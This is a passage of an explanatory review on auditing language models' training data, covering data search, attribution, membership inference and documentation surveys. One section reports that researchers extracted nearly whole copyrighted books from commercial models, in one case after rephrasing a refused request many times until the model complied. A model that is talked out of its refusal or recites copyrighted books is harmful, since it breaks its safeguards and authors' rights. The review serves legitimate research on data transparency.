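If the detection rate s and the false-alarm rate f are the same for both datasets, the difference between the measured rates is (s − f) times the difference between the true rates. A bad detector would then misjudge the amount of hate but still correctly identify which dataset has more. However, f may differ between the datasets. If f rose by 0.046 percentage points, or one extra false alarm in about 2,200 captions, that would produce the whole measured increase without any more hate.

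The paper's examples include false alarms. One caption that fails the test urges readers to tell a man "to BURN these pants!!", and another describes a personalised T-shirt. If the larger dataset contains proportionally more joke T-shirts, its failure rate will rise. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the audit, also found that removing images a classifier rated as explicit left some hateful captions in the dataset, because the classifier assessed only the images. This finding does not depend on comparing the two datasets.

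### Models trained on the two datasets

Birhane and colleagues also compared models trained on the two datasets, all with the same design and 428 million parameters. They gave the models photographs of 597 people and had them choose the best of eight labels: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". They also tested OpenAI's original CLIP model, which was trained on a private dataset of 400 million image-caption pairs.

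| Training data | All faces labelled "human being" | Black men labelled "criminal" | Black women labelled "criminal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 13.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% |
| LAION-400M | 18.6% | 14.0% | 21.2% |
| LAION-2B-en | 9.4% | 77.4% | 41.3% |

The increase for Black men is far too large to result from the choice of photographs. But the experiment had only one model for each dataset, so it can't show how much the results would vary if someone trained the same model again. The models' file names indicate that the amount of training also differed, with one model processing about 13 billion pairs, counting repeats, and the other 32 billion. A rise of 0.046 percentage points in hateful captions seems a weak explanation for a fivefold rise in such a specific error, and nobody traced the error to particular captions.

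The test probably exaggerates the problem. Every person in the photographs has a neutral expression, a plain white background and the same grey T-shirt, which makes the pictures look rather like police photographs. "Human being" is also an unusual caption for a portrait, and the test included no ordinary label such as "woman". *DataComp* (2023) describes a similar test that included labels for combinations of race and gender. Its models classed human faces as non-human at most 0.1% of the time in any group, which suggests that the low scores for "human being" came largely from the choice of labels. The 0.1% figure doesn't refute the result for Black men, because it doesn't cover labels such as "criminal" and those models had trained on images with blurred faces.

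Later studies compared many more models. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) tested whether model size, design, training dataset and dataset size predicted bias in models like CLIP, and its title gives the main finding. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) evaluated 194 models trained on 24 datasets, ranging from early collections of 12 to 15 million pairs to LAION-5B. Its conclusion that scaling is not enough to reduce bias does not imply that scale makes bias worse, since bias could also stay the same as datasets grow. Some of the 24 datasets were filtered in different ways from similar web crawls, so the study has a much better chance of separating the effect of filtering from that of size than a comparison of two models does.

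## Tests that trace a finished model back to its data

An auditor can also work backwards from a finished model's answer to the training documents that might explain it. If the corpus is open, much of this work is searching, and software can now look up a phrase in trillions of tokens in well under a second. If the corpus is closed, the auditor has to judge from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on a text, and for most texts that evidence is weak.

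### Searching trillions of tokens

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) described a search engine that sorts the corpus once, in advance, because reading the whole corpus for every search would be far too slow. The engine builds a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. In the word "banana", the texts starting at each letter are, in alphabetical order, "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", so the suffix array is 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. For example, "an" begins the second and third entries, so it occurs twice, at positions 4 and 2.

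To find a phrase, the engine checks the middle of the list, determines which half must contain the phrase, and repeats the process on that half. A list of 5 trillion positions takes about 42 steps, and doubling the corpus adds one more. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, infini-gram counts a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is. The index needs seven bytes per token, or about 10 terabytes for that corpus, and one large computer built it in two days. At the same rate, an index of the 33 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need about 230 terabytes. Storing it would be a small expense for a company that can train such a model.

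A later version uses a compressed index that takes up 44% as much space as the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one computer and estimated that all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 computer-days. Searches are slower, taking up to 0.4 seconds for a short phrase and up to 25 seconds for one of 1,000 characters.

Xu and colleagues used it to search corpora for questions from 24 published tests. They split each test item into overlapping 50-character pieces and called the item "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces appeared in a corpus. Twelve of the tests had a notable number of dirty items, and the highest share was about 40%, for a reading test called SQuAD. For reading tests, however, they searched for the passage that the questions are about, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia. Having read the passage helps a model,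 but less than having read the answers.

Searches for exact wording miss synonyms, so a search for "vicarious trauma" will not find a page that calls it "compassion fatigue". *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) uses a language model to suggest related terms, then searches for them with infini-gram. On 301 test topics, the original terms matched 69.6% of the relevant documents on average, and adding terms suggested by Claude Opus 4.6 raised this to 85.0%. But the longer list of terms matched 3.8 million documents per topic, of which only about 228 were relevant. After the system narrowed the search and ranked the results, the top 1,000 contained 39% of the relevant documents. The method is useful for exploring a corpus, but an auditor could not rely on it to show that a subject is absent.

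### Matching an answer to documents

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used infini-gram to show users of Ai2's open models which parts of an answer appear word for word in the training data. Their system works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest matching passage that starts at each position in the answer, and drops any passage that lies inside a longer one.
2. It multiplies together the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keeps the passages with the lowest results, which tend to be long or contain rare words. It keeps about one passage for every 20 tokens of the answer.
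3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages, and excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight.

Trying every possible passage length in step 1 would be slow, so the system goes to each position in the answer and looks up all the text from there to the end. That text is rarely in the corpus, but the search still ends at the place in the sorted list where it would have been. One of the two entries next to that place shares the longest possible opening with the text, so one search per position is enough.

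For the largest model it supports, OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, covering every stage of training. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds per answer.

The OLMoTrace team warns that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. In one of their examples, a model correctly solved a competition problem, and OLMoTrace found one line of its working word for word in the post-training data. The line calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The model may have memorised it, or it may have learned the method from thousands of other calculations, in which case it would have written the same line without seeing this document. A document can also teach a model something without sharing a long phrase with its answer.

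Small changes in wording can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test in which researchers renamed the variables in computer code and then tried to find the original. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many other programs also contain.

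### How often the model saw something

Instead of tracing one answer, researchers can ask whether a model does better on subjects that its corpus mentions more often. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each number appears in The Pile and then gave arithmetic problems to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters trained on that corpus. They compared the tenth of the numbers that appear most often with the tenth that appear least often:

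gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two worked examples in the prompt, the gap was 78 percentage points for multiplication and 17 for addition. The model was over 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23. There was almost no gap for converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the end. These results suggest that the model had not learned a general method of multiplication. But frequency may not explain the whole gap, because round numbers such as 10 and 20 are both common in text and easier to multiply.

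In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did the same for facts and added an experiment to test the cause. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when the corpus had around ten such documents, and over 55% when it had 10,000. People given the background text did best on the rarer questions, so those questions were not simply harder.

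Kandpal and colleagues then took a sample of questions, deleted all the documents they had counted for them, which removed about 30% of C4, and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. On questions that had lost many documents, it did much worse than a model trained on all of C4. The two models differed little on questions that had lost only a few, because neither could answer them. The counts are rough. The researchers read a sample of 300 documents and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

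Counts also depend on which name the auditor searches for. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions using different names for the same person or thing. Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ, but identified Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms, as an actor. Accuracy rose with how often the name used in the question appeared in the training data, and often with the total frequency of all the person's names. An auditor who counts only the usual name will therefore underestimate what the model learned about someone from the corpus. Testing the model with only that name may overestimate what it can recall.

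Frequency also matters when a developer updates a model with new documents. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that the frequency of a person, place or organisation best predicted whether a model would learn updated facts about it. Even for the frequent ones, the models improved in the first few passes over the documents and then got worse.

The way documents phrase a claim can matter as much as the number of documents. Mun and colleagues compared what Pythia and Olmo 3 models know about general claims, such as that airplanes are fast, with how the training documents express those claims. Larger models did better on pairs of words that appear together more often than chance would predict, but smaller models did not. Models of every size were less able to adjust a claim to the circumstances when the documents simply repeated it. This is only a correlation,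 but it agrees with the team's experiment on invented categories.

Ordinary vocabulary can predict test scores too. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared the words in a corpus with the words in a test:

mismatch = −Σ Q(w) log P(w)

Here Q(w) is the share of words in the test that are w, and P(w) is the same share in the corpus. The mismatch is low when words common in the test are also common in the corpus. Kim and colleagues trained models with up to 3.36 billion parameters on several corpora, and models trained on a corpus with a lower mismatch generally scored higher.

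They then kept only the documents in the DCLM corpus that brought its vocabulary closest to that of seven tests, and trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on the same number of tokens each time. Scores on those tests rose by about 14 points for each one-bit drop in the mismatch, while scores on four other tests showed no trend. The experiment shows that a developer can raise a score by choosing data that resembles the test, without copying any of its questions. It does not show that vocabulary alone makes the difference, because choosing documents that share a test's words also means choosing documents about its subjects.

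### Estimating what one document changed

Frequency studies describe groups of questions and documents, while influence functions estimate how a model would differ if one document had been left out of its training data, without requiring a second model to be trained.

The method starts by treating every document as having a small weight in the training loss, and asks how the best parameters would move if the weight of one document, x, changed slightly. The answer is −H⁻¹∇L(x). The gradient ∇L(x) is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss on document x fastest. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Where the curve is shallow, a small push from one document moves the parameters a long way. Multiplying by the gradient of whatever the auditor wants to explain, f, gives the document's influence on it:

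I(x) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(x)

A small example shows how accurate this method can be. Suppose a model is a single number, trained to minimize its squared error on 100 measurements. The best number is their average, say 50. If one measurement is 149, the method estimates that removing it would lower the average by (149 − 50)/100, or 0.99, and the true drop is 1.00.

The method suits language models much less well. Developers stop training before the parameters reach their best values, and the Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has 49 billion billion entries, too many to store. Researchers therefore use approximations, and one of the best known, EK-FAC, ignores interactions between a network's layers.

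The number of documents is an even bigger obstacle. For each question, the method computes a gradient for every document, which requires running the model forwards and backwards over the whole corpus. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimate that ranking a full corpus for one question takes roughly as much compute as pretraining itself. Researchers can process several questions in the same pass, but each question's gradient is as large as the model, so Ruis and colleagues could fit only about 80 in memory.

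### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to test whether models solve mathematical problems by recalling answers or by applying methods. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked a sample of 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line.

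The answer to a factual question appeared in the question's 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% of the time with the larger one. The answer to a mathematical question almost never appeared there, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. Many of the most influential documents for slope problems explained how to calculate a slope, in formulas or in computer code. A document that influenced one slope problem tended to influence others with different numbers, but each factual question depended on a largely separate set of documents.

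The pattern suggests that the models had learned procedures. It also means that an auditor is more likely to find the source of a fact than of a skill, because any one document usually had less influence on the mathematical answers. Ruis and colleagues checked their method by removing the most influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retraining the 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. They did not run this check on the pretraining data, which would have taken far more compute, and their sample covered only a small part of that data.

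### Attribution over a whole corpus

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, avoided sampling by compressing the gradients. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, and their method, TrackStar, reduced the gradient of each of the 365 million passages to 65,536 numbers, which are computed once and reused for every later question. At two bytes per number, the compressed gradients would fill about 48 terabytes, over 150 times as much space as the text of C4. For a 33-trillion-token corpus, they would fill about 10,000 terabytes.

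Researchers tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, using a collection of 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia. BM25, the search formula that OLMoTrace uses for ranking, was better at finding sentences that state the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding sentences that changed the model's answer. The researchers measured this change by training the finished model for one more step on each sentence and recording how much more likely the correct answer became. Many of the influential sentences didn't state the fact but made a common answer, or a name of the right kind, more likely in general.

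An auditor looking for the source of a claim therefore has to decide whether "source" means the page that contains the claim or the page that caused the model to produce it. The gap between the two narrowed as the models grew and trained on more text. The test also measures the effect of showing a model a sentence once more at the end of training, which may differ from the effect of leaving the sentence out of training entirely.

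These methods have particular trouble when many documents state the same fact, which is usually the case in a web corpus. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught it each fact. When one document stated each fact, a method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents stated each fact, fewer than 10% of the right ones appeared in its top 50. For EK-FAC, the figure fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 did well throughout, though the invented facts contained unusual words that made them easy to search for.

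Yu and colleagues found that only a few words in each document contained the evidence, and that the methods obscured it by averaging over all the others. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token the probability p, the gradient for that token contains the factor 1 − p, so a token predicted with 99% confidence counts for a hundredth of what it would without the factor. Because a model confidently predicts the facts it has learned well, the factor shrinks the signal from those facts. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and scored each document by its ten strongest tokens. In one test with 50 documents per fact, this raised the share of the right documents that a simple method found from 1% to 100%. Removing the factor also helped on an existing test with real facts, but nobody has shown that the correction works over an entire pretraining corpus.

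Other recent work questions how useful the estimates are. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimated influence only weakly matched the actual effect of removing examples or giving them more weight. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that text on science, technology, engineering and mathematics became more important late in training, so a document's influence depends partly on when the model was trained on it. The position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution methods by whether they help developers choose better pretraining data than other methods do at the same cost.

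### Clues to a closed corpus

If a developer releases the parameters but not the data, the parameters still hold some information about how often the model saw a name. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts such as which instrument a musician plays. Inside some models, a single simple formula turns the representation of almost any musician into that of the right instrument:

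o ≈ Ws + b

Here s represents the musician and o the instrument, and the researchers estimated W and b from eight examples. The formula worked well once the two names had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, and about 4,000 times for a 1-billion-parameter one. It didn't matter whether they appeared together early or late in training.

Merullo and colleagues then worked backward, using the quality of the formula to predict how often a name appeared in the corpus. Their predictor also worked on a model and corpus that were not used to build it. It gives only a rough range, but it beat predictions based on how accurately or confidently the model answers. A cruder method is to use an open corpus to get some idea of what is common or rare in a closed one. Kandpal and colleagues found that questions ranked in much the same order by number of relevant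 documents across five separately collected corpora, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

### Membership inference

A membership inference test tries to tell from the model alone whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text and concludes that the model trained on it if the loss is low. This confuses familiar text with easy text, since a model will also find a standard software licence or a cliché easy to predict. Stronger versions train many additional models, some with the text and some without it, and compare the target model's loss with both groups:

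ratio = p(loss | trained with the text) / p(loss | trained without the text)

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the text was in the training data. The test works only if the two groups of models have clearly different losses. With large corpora they usually don't, because training once on one document among billions changes a model very little. In the memorisation experiments described earlier, models trained on the largest datasets completed passages from their training data no better than passages that were not in it.

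Overlap between texts makes it unclear what counts as being in the training data. A news report may be missing from a corpus that contains six other articles quoting most of it. A test that identifies the report as part of the corpus is then wrong, even though most of the report's sentences are there. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, cite this overlap as one reason outsiders cannot easily use such tests to check a developer's claims about its data.

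Researchers score these tests by how often they rate a text from the training data above one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tried several tests on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Most scored barely above 0.5, which the researchers attributed to large datasets, few passes over the data and the unclear boundary between texts inside and outside the corpus. They also explained that some earlier studies had looked more successful because they compared older texts from the training data with newer texts from outside it, so a test could score well just by telling old from new.

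In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the tests had failed because they were too simple. They used a kind of test that requires training many additional models, in this case with up to 1 billion parameters. It beat guessing, but its score stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions. Many verdicts on individual texts were close to coin flips, because they changed when the researchers retrained the model with different random choices. Nobody outside a large company could run this test on a leading commercial model, since it would mean training many similar models.

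It is easier to test whether a model was trained on a whole collection of texts than on a single text, because weak signals add up. Suppose the model's average loss is 0.05 standard deviations lower on an author's texts than on comparable texts. That difference is undetectable in one text, but for the average of 10,000 texts it is five times the standard error, which chance would almost never produce. However, pooling also magnifies every other difference between the two collections. If the comparison texts are slightly newer or more technical, that alone can produce a statistically significant result.

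### Why a score is not proof

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that an author cannot fairly accuse a developer of training on a book without knowing the test's false-positive rate, which is how often the test would give a positive result if the model had not trained on the book. Measuring this rate directly would require models like the accused one but trained without the book, which the author does not have. The usual substitute is to run the test on texts the model cannot have seen, such as books published after its training ended. But those books differ from the author's in date, and probably in style and subject, so the false-positive rate measured on them may not apply to the author's book.

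Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. One is a string that an author chose at random and inserted in a text before publishing it. Suppose the author picks one of 1,000 random strings, publishes only that one, and later measures the model's loss on all of them. If the model was not trained on the text, the published string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. The false-positive rate is therefore known exactly, without any additional models.

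This only helps authors who planned ahead. A filter may delete a string of random characters, and a model that rewrites the text probably would. Even if the string survives, a model trained on the text may not learn it from a single copy. A publisher could repeat it across thousands of pages, but deduplication programs are designed to find that kind of repetition.

The other acceptable evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word, because chance cannot explain such a match. A model with a loss of 2 on ordinary text gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, so its chance of producing a particular run of 50 tokens is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. An auditor still has to rule out passages that anyone could complete, such as counting to 100, and passages supplied in the user's prompt.

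### Getting models to recite books

For *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues divided books, including novels, into overlapping passages of 100 tokens. They gave a model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Because the models' parameters were public, the researchers could calculate this without generating any text.

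When prompted with passages from the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a better than even chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens for 42% of the book, compared with about 4% for Meta's earlier Llama 1 65B. To reach even odds over 50 tokens, a model has to give each correct token a probability of nearly 99% on average. Llama 3.1 70B's results for most other books were much lower, and for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the figure was 0.13%. Models memorise text that is repeated many times in their training data, and passages from Harry Potter appear all over the web, so the low figure for *Sandman Slim* does not show that Meta left that book out of its data.

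Commercial models can also reproduce books they were trained on, although their developers train them not to. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, even though the researchers made no attempt to get around either model's safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but produced 95.8% of one book after the researchers had rephrased the request many times. GPT-4.1 needed far more attempts and stopped after about 4%. These models have since been replaced. The differences between them partly reflect how firmly each refused, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models by how much they had memorised.

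Recitation proves that the text was in the training data in some form, but not where the developer got it. A model could learn a famous paragraph from reviews, quotation sites or fan pages. Such excerpts are a much less plausible source when the model can recite most of a novel in order, but the full text could still have come from a licensed archive, a pirate library or a web page that a crawler happened to fetch.

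### Access and what it can answer

The methods differ in what an auditor has to obtain first, and the more informative ones tend to need more from the developer.

| Method | Access needed | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | Corpus, or a search service for it | Content: whether and how often a wording occurs |
| OLMoTrace | Index of the corpus and the model's answer | Content, with leads on provenance |
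| Frequency studies | Corpus counts and the model's answers | Effect, for groups of questions |
| Influence functions | Corpus, parameters and a great deal of computation | Effect of single documents, as an estimate |
| Membership inference | The model's probabilities, and ideally many similar models | Content, with an uncertain error rate |
| Planted strings | The model's probabilities, and a string published before the crawl | Content, with a known error rate |
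| Extraction | Ability to prompt the model | Content, if the model memorised the text |

A developer could spare authors most of this work without publishing its corpus. Shen and colleagues describe an intermediate form of access that lets outsiders check whether a particular web page or book is in the dataset. An infini-gram index could do this in seconds, and far more reliably than a membership inference test. Outsiders would still have to trust that the index covers everything the developer used, because checking for undisclosed data requires knowing what to test for. Shen and colleagues also point out that questioning a model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the developer told the truth about what it paid its data workers.

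## Surveys of what developers document

Outsiders have to test finished models for traces of their training data mainly because developers rarely publish a full record of that data. Researchers have proposed standard formats for such records since 2018. Surveys of developers' reports show that most developers who release open-weight models state how much text they used but give few details about where it came from.

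### Datasheets and documentation debt

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that dataset creators write a datasheet for each dataset, just as makers of electronic components supply a datasheet with each part's operating characteristics and test results. The form has about 50 questions on why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what others should use it for, and who will distribute and maintain it. Gebru and colleagues wanted people, not software, to fill in the form because they hoped that answering the questions would lead creators to reconsider their choices. They also warned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

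Some of the questions, such as which software collected the data, are as easy to answer for a huge corpus as for a small one, but others, such as whether the dataset contains anything confidential, get harder as the corpus grows. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that people who assemble a dataset from websites may be unable to ask those who appear in it for consent.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that developers who rely on ever larger datasets build up "documentation debt", where the datasets are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. They proposed that developers budget for documentation in advance and collect only as much data as they can thoroughly document within that budget.

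How strict this limit is depends on what "thoroughly" means. It would rule out any corpus of trillions of tokens if someone had to read every document, but it would hardly restrict anyone if a list of sources and some statistics were enough.

BookCorpus is the best-known example of documentation debt. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled it from free books on Smashwords, a self-publishing site, and described it in one paragraph and six summary statistics. Google used it to train BERT, and OpenAI used it for GPT models. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) provided the missing datasheet years later.

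BookCorpus's creators reported 11,038 books, but Bandy and Vincent found only 7,185 different ones, six of which appeared five times each. Ninety-eight files were empty, and others were shorter than the stated minimum of 20,000 words. Romance made up about a quarter of the collection. Many books carried notices forbidding redistribution, and one such sentence appeared 111 times.

Bandy and Vincent could not find out who had collected the books, over what period, or whether anyone had kept the original files. The creators no longer offered the dataset for download, so Bandy and Vincent obtained it through a security flaw in the creators' website. They could not be sure that their copy was the version used to train BERT.

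BookCorpus was small enough to document. It has about 985 million words, which one person could read in 33 working years, and a standard file-comparison program confirmed nearly all the duplicates. When the creators made the dataset, they could have recorded on a single page the facts that nobody could later recover. The case is therefore better evidence for documenting data early than for keeping datasets small.

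### Documenting a large corpus

In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) set out to show that the creators of a large corpus could document it themselves. The Pile contains about 260 billion tokens, roughly 200 times as many as BookCorpus. They divided it into 22 components and published each component's size, its share of the corpus and how many times a model would read it. They also released their code and committed to publishing a datasheet. They argued that developers should document questionable material instead of removing it, because what is acceptable depends on how people will use the model.

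The team relied mostly on software to estimate profanity, identify topics and find the words that most often appear near mentions of gender, religion and race. "Unarmed" and "criminal", for example, were among the words most strongly associated with phrases such as "black man". These measurements are rough. The profanity checker flagged the common German word "die", so the team ran it only on sentences that another program had classified as English.

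The documentation also contained a clue to the cut-off mathematics problems that Elazar and colleagues later found. It gave their average length as 8.00 kibibytes, or 8,192 bytes, a suspiciously round number in computing.

Ai2 has since documented much larger datasets for its Olmo models, including the 5.9 trillion tokens of Dolma 3's training mix. A developer can evidently record the sources, filters and proportions of a corpus of several trillion tokens. But these records mostly describe the whole corpus or large parts of it, so they may not show when a smaller part is much worse than the average.

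In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) found this problem in datasets for training and testing the safety of AI models. They audited 20 datasets, assessing the Hausa, Swahili and French portions of each separately. Some text that the datasets' creators had described as written by native speakers was machine-translated from English. One project processed Hausa and Swahili in the same way, but the Swahili text comfortably met the project's standard for translation quality and the Hausa text did not. They found no Hausa or Swahili material on self-harm or sexual content written by native speakers in any of the datasets.

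The audit covered only three languages, and safety datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora. Their small size makes the result more worrying, because even a collection of 20,000 examples can have a misleading description. To avoid this in a web corpus, a developer would need separate figures for each language and source, which software can produce, and checks by people who read the language.

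### How datasets and companies score

*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes that the paper proposing datasheets has more than 2,000 citations, but that recent studies find such documents often inconsistent and incomplete. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined datasets on four public repositories. It found a licence or terms of use for 79% of the datasets and a description of unsuitable uses for only 2%. None had a list of corrections or an explanation of what happens to old versions.

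The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each of which requires a particular piece of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, was published in December 2025 and covers 13 companies. Twenty indicators concern training data. Twelve cover how the company acquired the data, three cover how the company processed it, and five cover properties such as size and languages.

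The website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies tended to score poorly on data acquisition and data properties. Some companies that release their models' parameters still scored low overall, including DeepSeek (32 out of 100) and Alibaba (26). IBM scored 95, so it must have met at least 15 of the 20 data indicators, and a commercial developer can evidently disclose most of the information the index covers.

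The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. This does not prove that companies disclosed less, because Wan and colleagues replaced many indicators and made others stricter. A better sign that disclosure declined is that only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier. Some companies also stopped publishing specific facts. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation and energy used in training, but in 2025 it did not.

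### Disclosure from one release to the next

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied 24 of the index's indicators to individual models instead of companies. They examined the technical reports and related official documents for 41 entries from 17 model families, where each entry is a model or a group of models released together. They counted only information about pretraining. They used ChatGPT to propose scores, then both checked every score against the documents.

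The average score was 8.90 out of 24. The 27 open-weight entries averaged 5.19 and the 14 open-data entries averaged 16.07. This gap is partly built into the comparison, since the researchers used the availability of data and code both to sort the models into groups and to score them. The results for individual indicators are more informative:

| What the documents had to provide | Open-weight entries (of 27) | Open-data entries (of 14) |
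|---|---|---|
| Size of the corpus | 23 | 14 |
| Purpose of each processing step | 14 | 14 |
| How the developer carried out each step | 6 | 14 |
| All the methods used to acquire data | 5 | 14 |
| Five largest public sources | 1 | 8 |
| Share of each language | 2 | 0 |
| Share of each subject or kind of source | 0 | 3 |
| Enough detail to rebuild the data | 0 | 14 |
| A named outside party with direct access | 0 | 0 |
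| Overlap between the corpus and every reported test | 0 | 0 |

Fifteen of the 24 indicators concern the content, sources or processing of the data. The open-weight entries averaged 2.4 points on these 15, and the open-data entries averaged 10.7. The open-weight entries earned more than a third of their points for stating the size of the corpus.

Islam and Zaman also compared successive releases in ten families. The later release scored lower in 11 of the 24 comparisons, higher in six and the same in seven. The decline was smaller for the 15 data indicators, on which the later release scored lower in seven comparisons, higher in four and the same in 13. Most of the other drops in score came from missing details about computing hardware.

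Meta's Llama models show how disclosure can improve in one respect and get worse in another.

| Model | What Meta disclosed about sources | Acquisition (of 7) | Processing (of 3) | Total (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Seven named sources, with the share of each | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Llama 2 | A new mix of publicly available sources | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 | Four broad categories, with the share of each | 0 | 3 | 8 |

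For Llama 1, Meta reported that 67% of the training mix came from Common Crawl, 15% from C4, 4.5% each from GitHub, Wikipedia and books, 2.5% from scientific papers on arXiv and 2% from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For Llama 3.1, it reported a mix of 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. The later report describes in more detail how Meta cleaned its data, but these categories don't show how much of the data came from books.

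DeepSeek's scores fell from 6 to 3 over six entries. The last, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, met only one data indicator, the size of the corpus. Olmo scored 15, 17 and 17 over three releases. Olmo 3 met 13 of the 15 data indicators, up from 11 for its predecessor, but its total did not change because it lost credit for details about computation and about any earlier models it was derived from.

### What a score measures

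A disclosure score depends heavily on the wording of the indicators. No model met the indicator for outside access, although anyone can download the corpora behind several of them. The developer has to name an independent organisation with direct access to the data, and publishing the data does not count. Meta received no credit on the indicator for overlap with evaluation questions, because its published analysis for Llama 3.1 covered important evaluations but not every one it reported.

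Other indicators are easier to satisfy than they sound. A company that licenses data can earn the point for disclosing what it paid by stating that its contract forbids disclosure. A developer can also earn points for licensed data by stating that it used none. These are reasonable rules for measuring openness, but the disclosures for two models with the same score may contain very different amounts of information.

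No one checks the documents against the corpus, either. BookCorpus's creators would probably have earned a point for reporting its size, although more than a third of the files were duplicates. A published language breakdown might also be wrong. Islam and Zaman cite a 2022 audit by Kreutzer and colleagues that found mislabelled languages and poor-quality text in multilingual web corpora.

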